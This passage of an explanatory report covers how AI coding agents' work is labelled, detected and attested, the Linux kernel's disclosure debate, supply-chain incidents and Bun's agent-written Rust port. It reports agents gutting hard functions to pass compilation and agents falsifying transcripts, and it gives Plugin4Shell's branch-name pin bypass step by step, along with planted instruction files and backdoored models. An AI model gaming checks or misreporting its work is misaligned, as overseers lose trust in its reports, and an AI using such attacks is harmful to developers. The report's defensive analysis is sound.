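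The results for unseen agents matter because new agents appear all the time. TF-IDF learned words typical of the agents in its training data, and these hardly helped it find Claude Code's commits. XGBoost did better, but at the score threshold chosen for the known agents it flagged only 0.5 per cent of them. It did well on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, with AUCs of at least 0.893. But these three agents together have only 1,548 commits in the whole collection, and the detector may have recognised them mainly because they write long messages, as Claude Code does.

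Known agents can also change. The June 2025 detector's AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining. As the AUC fell, fewer of Copilot's commits used its standard message format, which may explain the change. Someone who used this detector to estimate Copilot's share of a project's code might have wrongly reported that the share was falling.

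A more capable model did not solve the problem. Horikawa and colleagues gave 16 labelled examples to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and had it score a balanced sample of 4,000 commits. Its AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost on the same commits, and the difference could be due to chance. CodeBERT, an older model trained on code, had the highest AUC on this sample, 0.852, when given only the commit messages. Its AUC was 0.589 when given only the code.

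Human commits are changing too. Their messages have grown longer since 2020, and XGBoost separated agent commits from human commits made in 2023 and 2024 better (AUC 0.841) than from current ones. People may be writing more or using AI to write their messages, and some recent commits counted as human may be unlabeled agent work.

### Why two other studies report higher scores

In January 2026, Ghaleb's *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* reported an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97.2 per cent. TF-IDF's F1 for agent commits is only 40 per cent, but Ghaleb's classifier had an easier task. All 33,580 pull requests in the study came from agents, and the classifier had to identify which of five agents had submitted each one. If it were given a person's pull request, it would have to attribute it to one of those agents.

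The 97.2 per cent figure is also an average weighted towards common agents. Codex submitted 65 per cent of the pull requests and was easy to recognise, but the classifier found only 57 per cent of Claude Code's pull requests. Ghaleb suggests that project maintainers could use the models to flag undisclosed AI work, but the experiment did not test this use.

Horikawa and colleagues calculated a weighted F1 of 0.919 for the TF-IDF detector, but its F1 for agent commits alone is 0.40. The weighted score is higher because most commits are human, and the detector usually labels those correctly.

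*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) corrects part of Ghaleb's January study. It again uses a classifier to identify agents from their pull requests, but first removes trailers, links, templates and the agents' names. Removing these labels also changed measurements that seem unrelated to them. A trailer sits on its own line, so adding one to a one-line commit message makes it multi-line. With the labels in place, 84 per cent of the agent Devin's messages had more than one line, but without them only 28 per cent did. The proportion of multi-line messages had been the most important measurement in the January study.

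The five agents remained easy to tell apart without their labels, with a weighted F1 of 0.96. Claude Code was the exception, as its F1 in a text-only version of the test fell from 0.72 with the labels to 0.45 without them.

Ghaleb also tested AgenTag on distinguishing agents from people, which is closer to the question that maintainers face. Its F1 was 0.89 on a set of pull requests split evenly between the two. With only the title and description of each pull request, it scored 0.85, and 0.81 on new repositories from a group in which both agents and people had submitted work. With the code alone, it scored 0.65. A pull request is easier to classify than a single commit because it usually contains a description and often several commit messages.

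Most of the remaining difference comes from the balanced set. If AgenTag found 89 per cent of agents' pull requests and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of people's, its F1 on that set would be about the reported F1. Among 10,000 pull requests, 590 of them from agents, it would then find 525 of the agents' and wrongly flag about 1,035 of people's. Its precision would be 34 per cent, almost the same as TF-IDF's, although it would find many more of the agents' contributions. Agents may well account for a larger share of pull requests than of commits, which would raise its precision.

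AgenTag's AUC of 0.84 for unseen agents measures how well the system can tell a new agent from the four it already knows. Horikawa and colleagues instead measured how well a detector can tell a new agent from people, which a project needs to know if it wants to find undisclosed agents.

### Agent work under human labels

All these measurements depend on the human labels being correct, and some are not. Ghaleb searched 6,618 pull requests that an earlier dataset had labelled as human and found explicit signs of AI use in 334 (5.0 per cent). Pull requests from agents that left no sign would add to this number. If the Lean project had been in such a dataset, a rule based on labels would have counted 1,990 agent commits as human.

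Labelling errors are probably more common among the commits and pull requests that a detector flags. Of the pull requests labelled as human that AgenTag rated more than 90 per cent likely to come from an agent, 39 per cent contained explicit signs of AI use, which Ghaleb had removed from the classifier's input. This suggests that some apparent false alarms are correct, and that the detectors' real precision is higher than measured.

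Nobody knows how much higher the true precision is. If a fifth of the 590 false alarms in the earlier table were agents' commits, the precision would rise from 33 to 47 per cent. But the 8,820 commits that the detector did not flag would also include unlabelled agent commits, which would lower its recall. The wrong labels also train the detector to classify some agent commits as human. Horikawa and colleagues say that the overall direction of the error is unknown, and they plan to inspect high-scoring human commits by hand.

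The labels hidden in the experiment also came from commits whose makers had left them on. People who remove a label may use agents differently, for instance by editing the code more or rewriting the commit message, so the study can't show how well a detector would find their commits.

Horikawa and colleagues therefore advise maintainers who need to identify agent commits to require disclosure, as the Linux kernel does, and to check for the trailer automatically. They would also like coding tools to record the agent in signed data instead of an optional line of text, partly because maintainers often combine several commits into one when they accept a pull request, which can separate a label from the code it describes. An automated check can reject a commit whose author admits to using an agent but forgot the trailer. It cannot detect a missing trailer if the author says nothing, and it would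 have accepted every false Copilot label that VS Code added.

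## The Linux kernel's rule and signed records of origin

Detectors can't reliably find an agent's commits when the label is missing, so a project that cares about origin has to require a person to take responsibility for every change, whoever or whatever wrote it, or ask contributors for a signed record of how the change was made. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, rely mainly on personal responsibility. Registries such as npm support signed records for finished packages, and several groups want similar records for agents' work.

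### What a person certifies by signing

Kernel developers discussed AI tools at their 2025 Maintainers Summit. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that they concluded a human must be accountable for every patch (a proposed change), contributors should disclose their tools, and purely machine-generated submissions were not welcome. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a written policy, promised to draft one but did not commit to enforcing it. The *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that the policy was added to the main kernel on 10 February 2026.

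The policy, Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line. Every kernel patch needs at least one of these lines, with a person's name and email address. By adding it, the person agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short statement that the project introduced in 2004, after a company had claimed that Linux contained its code. The signer certifies one of these things:

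- They wrote at least part of the change and have the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- The change builds on earlier work whose licence allows this.
- Somebody else who certified the same thing gave them the change, and they have not modified it.

The signer also accepts that the contribution and their name will stay on public record.

This certificate covers the right to submit code. A signer doesn't promise that the code works, or even that they have read it. The AI policy adds those duties by requiring the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The policy says agents may not sign because only humans can legally certify the certificate. An agent that looks for bugs must try to reproduce each one, test its fix and say what it could not test, and it must never send anything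 to the maintainers itself.

If the code turns out to be faulty, the maintainers know whom to ask. But a Signed-off-by line is plain text, like Git's author field, and it looks the same whether the signer skipped the review or spent a day on it.

A companion document in the kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, calls for more detail when a tool wrote a meaningful part of a contribution, including its description. It does not apply to spelling corrections, autocompleted names or automatic reformatting. Contributors should describe which tools they used, which parts the tools affected and how they tested the result. They should also include the prompts if a few prompts produced most of the code, though a summary is enough for a longer session. Maintainers can then treat the patch like any other, ask for more tests or an explanation, review it after human-written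 work, or reject it.

QEMU, a program that imitates one type of computer on another, uses the same certificate, but in June 2025 its developers adopted a policy of declining any contribution they believe contains AI-generated content. They argued that the copyright status of such content is unsettled, so contributors cannot credibly certify that they have the right to submit it. The policy still let people use AI for research or debugging if none of its output went into the contribution. A ban like this is no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, and it gives someone who uses an agent anyway a stronger reason to hide it.

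### The argument over the label

The kernel's policy originally also required a line in this form:

```
Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]
```

The last two items were optional and named specialised tools for analysing code. On 1 July 2026, Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, proposed replacing the agent and model with the single word "LLM", for large language model. He argued that reviewers who want to take special care with LLM-assisted patches could still identify them without the other details.

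The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping the line, in a patch called *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. His reasons, which Pinchart (2026) quotes in a reply to the patch, were that not everybody followed the rule, that the line gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear why the project was collecting the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the line was already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel, in an answer that Stoakes (2026) quotes in the same discussion. He didn't care which name people put there, as long as he knew that he was reviewing a language model's work. If he suspected that someone had left the line out, he could ask, and he would hold them responsible if they lied.

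Laurent Pinchart, whom Stoakes quotes in a later message, thought most people in the discussion cared most about how a contributor had used AI. Konstantin Ryabitsev had instructed his agent to write lines such as "LLM [design, codegen, tests]", where "codegen" means writing the code. Such a line would help a reviewer more than a product name, because a patch with model-written tests needs different checks from one with model-written code.

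Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* circulated Brauner's change again on 22 July and asked whether there was a consensus for it. He said at least one maintainer was deleting the lines before accepting patches, which would undermine the whole policy. By 7 September, a copy of the Linux kernel documentation in one developer's repository had the shorter line, "Assisted-by: LLM", which could still include analysis tools. But on 5 November, the documentation on the project's website had no section on attribution. A step that had told agents to add the line no longer mentioned it, so the removal looks deliberate. The page still refers readers to guidelines on AI-generated content, so the project has probably not dropped disclosure altogether.

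The label "LLM" may well be enough for a reviewer, but an investigator has more use for the model's name. If a company discovered a backdoor in one version of its coding model, a project that had recorded model names could list the commits to check first. A project that had recorded only "LLM" would have to check every labelled commit. But the names are only as reliable as the people and tools that supply them, which was Layton's first complaint. A signed record is meant to avoid this problem by having software collect the details and a known party vouch for them.

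### How a signed record works

A signed record of origin, or attestation, relies on a hash function and a digital signature. The hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. SHA-256, the usual choice, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results (about 10⁷⁷), so in practice nobody can find a different file with the same hash. The signer creates the signature with a private key, which they keep secret, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

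1. The software that builds a package computes the hash of the finished file x, d = H(x).
2. It writes a record R that contains d and a description of how it made the file.
3. The signer uses the private key k to compute a signature, s = Sign(k, R).
4. A user who downloads a file x′ computes its hash and uses the public key K to check that

   Verify(K, R, s) = true and H(x′) = d.

5. The user also checks that K belongs to the party who should have signed, and that the description is acceptable, for example that it names the right repository.

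Step 4 fails if anyone changes even one character of the file or the record. But an attacker can write a new record and sign it with their own key. That record passes step 4, and only step 5 can detect it.

Two open specifications define what such a record should contain. In-toto defines the general format, with a "subject" (the files and their hashes) and a "predicate" (the claims about them). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds, which covers the build service and the source and dependencies it used. SLSA also sets levels of assurance. The first level requires only that a record exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the build steps.

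Long-lived private keys are risky because a thief can keep using a stolen one until somebody notices. Red Hat (2026), which sells tools for this, describes how the free service Sigstore avoids them. The signer logs in to prove their identity, or a build job proves which repository it belongs to. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties a new key to that identity, and lists the signature in a public log. Both npm and PyPI support records of this kind, and the lack of one helped expose the unauthorised release of Cline.

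Red Hat points out that npm and PyPI can already establish who triggered a release, and that the next step is to show what built it. Neither piece of information shows who or what wrote the source code.

### A record for one agent's change

Suppose the office asks a coding agent to make the invoice script recognise the word "statement" as well as "invoice". A record in the style of in-toto, much simplified and with invented values, might look like this:

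```
{
  "subject": { "name":   "forward_invoices.py",
               "sha256": "9c41...e07b" },
  "predicate": {
    "model":        "example-model-5",
    "instructions": { "AGENTS.md": "sha256:52af...d310",
                      "request":   "sha256:c8e6...71b4" },
    "tools":        ["read_file", "edit_file", "run_tests"],
    "tests":        { "passed": 41, "failed": 0 },
    "approver":     "maria@example.com"
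  }
}
```

Someone who receives the script and this record can verify some of the fields, but has to take the signer's word for much of the rest:

| Field | What a verifier can check | What the signer only asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | That the script has this hash | That the agent's work produced it |
| Model | Nothing, from the script alone | That this model wrote the change |
| Instructions | That a copy of each text has the recorded hash | That the agent read these texts and no others |
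| Tools | Nothing, without the agent's log | That the agent used these tools and no others |
| Tests | That the tests pass now, by running them again | That they passed before Maria approved the change |
| Approver | That somebody used Maria's key, if she signed separately | That she read and understood the change |

In NVIDIA's test of Codex, a record like this could have listed the project's own instruction file correctly and still left out the one the malicious library had planted. To include the planted file, the harness would have to log every text that reached the model.

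If the signing key is on the machine where the agent runs commands, a hijacked agent could sign a false record. SLSA's third level addresses this problem for builds, and a harness could follow the same principle by sending its log to a separate service that signs it. That service can still sign only what it receives, so if it had signed the transcripts that some of the Hugging Face agents falsified, the false entries would have had valid signatures.

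A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't show that the code is safe or that anyone understood it. For example, Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored xz archives were valid.

### OpenFab and records of agents' sessions

The TODO Group, a network of people who run companies' open-source offices, has looked at how to extend these records to agents. Its July 2026 account begins with an agent's bug fix that passes all its tests and enters a project. Months later, an auditor asks which model and instructions produced the fix and who approved it, but the project's usual records don't show this. The same prompt may produce different code the next time, so the group wants to preserve evidence of the process instead of trying to reproduce it.

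Its example is OpenFab, an experimental open-source project that members saw at a meeting on 30 June. OpenFab works as follows:

1. A person describes in ordinary language what they want.
2. OpenFab turns this into a specification with criteria that software can check.
3. It writes or changes the code and runs the checks.
4. If the checks succeed, it produces a signed record, using in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore. The TODO Group calls such a record an AI bill of materials.
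5. A set number of people must approve the change, and nobody can approve and merge their own work alone.

The project stores the agent's operating instructions in a file with its code, so reviewers can see when someone changes them. Users can also copy the records along with the repository and verify them offline or after the project moves to another hosting site.

The second step moves some of the difficulty to an earlier stage, because if OpenFab misinterprets the request, the code can meet every criterion and still do the wrong thing. The Lean kernel similarly accepted a correct proof of the wrong statement. The TODO Group presents OpenFab as one possible approach and reports no results from using it. The group also leaves open what a bill of materials for AI work should cover, how tools would exchange such records, and how much extra work the records would create for developers.

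The approval rule gives more protection if the reviewers work independently. If two reviewers each miss a hidden weakness 30 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time. If both read just the agent's summary, and the summary leaves the weakness out, the second approval adds nothing. Red Hat tells reviewers to read the change itself rather than its description, because AI tools write convincing descriptions. OpenFab's record would look the same whether the reviewers worked independently or both read just the summary.

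In January 2026, the code editor company Cursor published a draft of a format called Agent Trace for comment. The format links ranges of lines in a file to the conversation that produced them, and labels each range as written by a person, an AI model, both or an unknown author. This is more precise than a co-author trailer, which applies to a whole commit. But the draft defined only how to record this information, not how to prove it, so a tool that writes an incorrect trailer could also write an incorrect Agent Trace record.

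Syzbot, Google's automated system for testing the kernel, already publishes simple session records. When Brauner proposed removing model names, an agent decided whether the patch was worth testing. Syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026) lists the agent's model (a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro), its instruction, its decision and its stated reason, which was that the patch changed only documentation. Anyone can open the patch and confirm this, but few decisions in a long coding session are as easy to check.

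### Prompts, secrets and storage

Session records are most useful when they are complete, but a complete record can contain things that nobody should publish. The office's request might mention a supplier's bank details. An agent investigating an error might open a settings file with a password in it, and the transcript would then include the file's contents. Red Hat recommends automatic scans for keys and passwords before a change enters a project, and a team could scan transcripts the same way. These scans look mostly for recognisable patterns, so they would find many access keys but probably not a confidential remark about a customer.

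The example record avoids publishing the request by including only its hash. The office can keep the text in a restricted store and show it to an investigator later, who can check that it matches. But a plain hash can reveal a short or predictable text. If an outsider knows the wording of the request except for a six-digit code, they can hash all million possibilities in about a second and see which one matches. The office can prevent this by adding a long random number r to the prompt p and publishing

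c = H(r, p).

It keeps r with the prompt and reveals both when an investigator needs them. If it loses or deletes the prompt, the hash is useless as evidence of what the agent was told.

Signing with Sigstore can also expose personal information, because its public log is permanent and includes the email address of anyone who signs with their own account. Red Hat sells a version that organisations can run privately, but outsiders then need the organisation's help to consult the log. Saving prompts in Git carries a similar risk. If a prompt in a public repository contains a password, the owner can't remove it from copies other people have made and can only replace the password.

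Full transcripts also take up a lot of space. The agents in the Lean project used about 30 billion tokens. At roughly four characters per token, that is 120 gigabytes of text, for a library of perhaps six megabytes. Much of that text would be repeated at each step, so a log that stored each piece once would be far smaller. Even so, few volunteer projects would want to keep such a log, and hardly anyone would read it unless something went wrong. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors are asked to include short prompts in full and summarize long sessions. This is a reasonable compromise for reviewers, but an investigator would often want the details that a summary leaves out.

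### Plugin4Shell: a recorded hash that nobody compared

A hash protects users only if some program compares it with the file they receive. On 17 September 2026 the security company AIR described in *Plugin4Shell* a case in which four popular coding agents did not make this comparison for plugins: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

The operator of a plugin marketplace can review one version of a plugin and record its Git commit identifier, a hash written as 40 characters. This practice, called pinning, is meant to ensure that users get the reviewed version even if the plugin's author later turns hostile or loses control of the repository. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains how an attacker who controls the repository could get around it in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot:

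1. The attacker creates a branch, a named line of development, and gives it the same 40 characters as the pinned commit for a name.
2. The attacker makes this the repository's default branch and puts malicious code in it.
3. The agent tells Git to switch to the pinned commit, and Git takes the 40 characters for the name of the branch.
4. The agent runs the plugin without checking which commit it has received.

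The hash function worked as it should, since the malicious commit had a different identifier. A second line in the agent's update script would have revealed this:

```
git checkout "$PIN"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN"
```

The first line switches to the pinned version, and the second compares the identifier of the version now in place with the one the marketplace recorded. Gemini CLI fetched plugins slightly differently but lacked the same comparison.

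AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. When a marketplace pins a newer version, the agent repeats the process, so the malicious code can reach people who installed the plugin long before, without any action on their part. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) adds that GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit identifiers, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them.

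AIR found the flaw in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot by mid-September. According to IlSoftware.it, GitHub replied that its site blocks such branches, and the researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Google said it was retiring Gemini CLI and would not fix the flaw there.

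AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which it says was unaffected. Its claim to have found the first supply-chain flaw in AI agents depends on a narrow definition, since a malicious skill in its own earlier research had already reached more than 26,000 agents. It is also unclear how many plugins had a pin to bypass. Red Hat wrote in August that Claude Code's marketplace offered no pinning by hash. Both accounts could be partly right if pinning was possible but uncommon. Anyone who controlled the repository of an unpinned plugin could change what users received without this flaw.

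The fix belongs in the agent, because that is where Git interprets the identifier. A marketplace can only limit which hosting sites it accepts. Seal, a proposal on the personal blog samy-blog.pages.dev, would have agents rehash every plugin file each time they load the plugin. This would also catch files altered after installation, but it would not cover what a plugin fetches while it runs. Red Hat notes that a plugin may rely on an MCP server, whose owner can change the server's responses without changing any of the plugin's files.

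### A clean package in one shop and a tampered one in another

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace offered altered versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about eleven hours. Cursor said that Anthropic had not developed these versions and that they affected at most 5,000 users, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

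The security firm Phorion discovered that somebody had added code to the beginning of an otherwise normal extension, where it ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the code tried to let the attacker log in to the machine remotely. It also sent back details including the user's name, email address and the names of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials. It did not send the settings' values, but the attacker could use the list to see which machines were worth returning to. Remote access failed on most machines because the code contained mistakes and because remote access needed administrator rights.

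Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) reports that Microsoft analysed the extension's code, confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems, and knew of no malicious copy in Microsoft's marketplace or on npm. Developers who installed the extension through Cursor were still at risk.

The publisher's name on the package didn't help either. According to *В расширение Claude Code для Cursor внедрили троян для удалённого доступа* (2026), a second-hand account, the attacker used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the package, which appeared there under Anthropic's verified account. A verified account shows that the marketplace once checked who the publisher was, but anyone who gains control of the marketplace can put that publisher's name on any file.

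Thoughtworks, a consultancy, advises companies to check signatures and records of origin wherever a tool supports them. A signature would have been most useful here if Anthropic had made it with its own key and the editor had checked it before loading the extension. The same signature would then be valid in every marketplace, and an intruder in one marketplace could not forge a new one. If the marketplace checks signatures itself, an intruder may be able to switch the check off.

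People also had trouble identifying the marketplace at fault. Phorion first named Open VSX, which supplies extensions for several other editors, and Help Net Security repeated this. menow.fr's *Claude Code* reports that Phorion corrected the name on 31 October and added version 2.1.312 to its list of affected versions, which had included only 2.1.313. Until then, users of editors such as Windsurf had reason to worry about a package they had probably never received, and Cursor users with version 2.1.312 might have thought they were safe.

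Cursor removed the extension, closed the whole marketplace and rebuilt it. But the malicious code had placed files outside the extension's folder, so removing or updating the extension could leave them behind. An affected machine may now show a harmless version number, so menow.fr suggests that companies check their installation history, which can show which version a machine received, from which marketplace and when.

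## The Bun rewrite: checking half a million lines ported by agents

Even when a label or signed record correctly shows that an agent wrote a change, somebody still has to decide whether to accept it. The developers of Bun faced this decision in May 2026, knowing that agents had written the code. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

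Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the work. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he explains how he did it and discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, so his employer benefits if the project looks like a success. But Bun's code is public, and outsiders have examined parts of it.

He wanted to get rid of memory errors. A program like Bun reserves pieces of memory and must free each exactly once. If it uses a piece after freeing it, or frees it twice, it may crash, and attackers can sometimes exploit such errors to take control. In Zig, programmers write most of the instructions for freeing memory themselves. Rust frees memory automatically, and its compiler rejects code that could use memory after freeing it. Programmers can bypass some of these checks in blocks marked `unsafe`, for example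 to call a library written in C.

### From Zig to Rust in 11 days

The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
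2. Agents translated three files as a trial and then all 1,448. One agent wrote each Rust file, two more looked for faults, and the agents then made corrections.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They ran Bun's tests and fixed failures until the whole suite passed on all six platforms.

When agents kept making the same kind of mistake, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when he asked them to make everything compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones, and others wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both problems stopped within hours.

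He merged the result on 14 May, adding 1,009,272 lines to the project. At Anthropic's list prices, the agents' work would have cost about $165,000. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

### What each check could find

Sumner relied most on Bun's existing tests. They are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests work on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million comparisons. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he made sure they were actually running.

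| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests | Results that differ from what a test expects | Anything that no test covers |
| Rust's compiler | Mixed-up types, and many memory errors | Wrong logic, and errors that involve `unsafe` code |
| Comparison with the Zig code | Steps that the port left out or changed | Lines that look alike but behave differently, and old bugs |
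| Review by other agents | Plausible mistakes that compile | Mistakes that the same model tends to overlook |
| Sumner's own reading | Faults in the method, and in the code he read | Faults in the code he didn't read |

The reviewing agents found faults that the compiler had accepted. In one case, Bun asked a C library to close a connection a moment later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The agent that found this fault was shown only the changed lines and told to assume they were wrong. It did not see the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, which might have persuaded it. But both agents were copies of Claude, so they were less independent than two people with different training.

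Comparing the two versions line by line has a weakness too, which this simplified example shows:

```
// Zig
assert(insert_stale(file) == expected);

// Rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

In Zig, `insert_stale` runs in every version of the program. In Rust, the compiler removes `debug_assert!` and everything inside it from the version users receive. The port therefore worked in the developers' debug version, but a feature that updates a web page while its code is being edited stopped working for some users. Sumner says most of the port's known regressions (things that used to work and then broke) came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different.

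### How long a person would need to read it

He read "a lot of the code" himself, comparing the Zig and Rust versions, but doesn't say how much. Reading all of it in 11 days would have been impossible for one person. Suppose a reviewer reads v lines an hour for six hours a day. Reading L lines in d days then takes

L / (6 × v × d) reviewers.

The table uses the 1,009,272 added lines and three assumed speeds.

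| Lines an hour | Total hours | Working days for one person | People needed for 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5,046 | 841 | 77 |
| 500 | 2,019 | 336 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 1,009 | 168 | 16 |

At 200 lines an hour, reading the port would take longer than the three engineer-years (about 660 working days) that Sumner allows for writing it by hand. A full review would take even longer, because the reader would also need to compare the Rust code with the Zig code, and agents were still rewriting the Rust code at up to 1,300 lines a minute.

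People could still read the riskiest parts. In July, about 27,000 lines of Bun's Rust code were inside `unsafe` blocks, and one person reading 200 lines an hour could get through them in about 23 working days. Zig has no equivalent keyword to search for, so the port made selective review easier. But whether an `unsafe` block is correct often depends on the code around it.

### Faults found after the merge

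According to the blog wiggels-dev, somebody opened a GitHub issue on 15 May, the day after the merge, saying that the Rust code failed basic checks with Miri. Miri runs Rust code and reports undefined behaviour, meaning operations whose results the language does not guarantee. abhay-byte's *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) explains that one function discarded the compiler's information about how long a piece of memory would remain valid. Other code could then use the memory after Bun had freed it, without any `unsafe` block of its own to warn a reader. The proposed fix marked the function as `unsafe`, which makes its callers responsible for using it correctly.

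Bun added regular Miri runs for parts of the code, and kt3k's *2026 W20* (2026), a digest of changes to the project, reports that the same work fixed another serious memory problem. Miri can't show that a program is free of such errors, though, because it detects only undefined behaviour that occurs in a particular run, according to Rust's documentation.

A week after the merge, Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI also produced, counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks and estimated that safe code could replace about 9,300 of them. Its first recommendation was to repair functions that were presented as safe but were not. Passing the compiler's checks therefore gave less assurance at the time of the merge than it would for a program written mostly in safe Rust.

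By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions and said the team had fixed them all. In one, an agent had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit and also triggered an old error, copied from the Zig code, that tried to write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program, which is usually safer than silently corrupting memory, as the Zig version would have done on macOS and Linux.

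The team also ran 11 rounds of security review with an Anthropic tool and says it dealt with the findings, but Sumner doesn't say what they were. The team started fuzzing all of Bun's parsers, the parts that read files and other structured text. Fuzzing means running code on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which Claude wrote and people reviewed.

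Most users got the new version long after the merge. Claude Code, which uses Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), followed on 20 August. The three months between the merge and the stable release gave the team time to find faults that the tests had missed, at some risk to the people who used the early versions.

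Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues, including a security problem. When Bun connects to a secure website, it should check that the site's certificate matches the address it requested. But if a program supplied its own `Host` header, the line in a request that names the site, Bun checked the certificate against that name instead. Some programs copy this header from their users, so a user could choose the name that the certificate had to match. It is unclear from the release notes whether the port introduced this problem or the Zig version also had it. According to the notes, the behaviour matched part of Node.js, a similar program that Bun is designed to imitate, so a compatibility test might have counted it as correct.

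### Does it matter who wrote the code?

Many programmers would say that it doesn't matter who wrote a program, because a computer follows the same instructions in the same way regardless. An author's name is at best a clue to a program's quality, while tests and proofs check the program itself. The clue can mislead, as when Jia Tan put a backdoor into xz after years of useful work. Bun's human developers knew their Zig code well and still left many memory errors in it. The Lean kernel would have accepted the agents' proof from any author. A project that rejects a thoroughly tested change only because an agent wrote it is giving weak evidence more weight than strong evidence.

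Bun offers some support for this view. Sumner counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version had fixed by July, compared with the 19 known regressions. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the port, because the team had been looking for old bugs to fix and users may not yet have encountered all the new ones.

How far the argument holds depends on how much the tests can miss. Let p be the probability that a change contains a certain fault before anyone tests it, and m the probability that the tests miss this fault. If correct changes always pass, the probability that a change which has passed still contains the fault is

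pm / (pm + 1 − p).

A proof that rules out the fault makes m zero, so the result is zero for any author. Suppose the tests miss half of these faults. If careful authors introduce the fault in 2 per cent of changes and careless authors in 10 per cent, it remains in about 1 per cent of the careful authors' accepted changes and 5 per cent of the careless authors'. In that case, knowing the author, human or agent, is still useful because it helps a reviewer estimate p.

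Tests also check only the behavior someone thought to specify. A poisoned model could add code that reacts only to a secret phrase, and all 60,624 of Bun's tests would pass unless one happened to contain that phrase. A dishonest person could do the same, so this is a reason to doubt the tests as much as the agents.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, makes a more practical objection. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. "Unreviewed" goes too far, since two agents reviewed every line and a person read some of them. Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team before the rewrite, but his question is fair. Rust's compiler partly answers it, because it now catches many of the memory errors that the tests had missed. But the port had little protection against logic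 errors beyond the tests and the agents' reviews, and most of the 19 regressions were logic errors.

Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether Bun's team fuzzed the old code. Sumner writes that the team already fuzzed some of its functions around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him in calls that it fuzzed nothing. They may be talking about different periods. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) points out that Zig also had tools for finding memory errors, but that Rust reports many of these errors earlier, when the program compiles. Its author thinks that thoroughly reorganising the Zig code might also have worked, and that nobody knows whether that or the rewrite would have cost less.

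### When agents write the tests too

Bun's tests existed before the port, so they could reveal mistakes made by the agents that wrote it. For a new feature, an agent often writes the code and its tests in the same session, and may put the same misunderstanding into both. For example, when the office asks for the invoice script to recognise the word "statement", the agent adds the word and a test with the subject "Your March statement", which passes. The script now also sends a PDF titled "Witness statement" to the accounts department, but no test covers that case because the agent didn't think of it. A person might make the same mistake, but a second person who wrote the tests from the original request might notice it.

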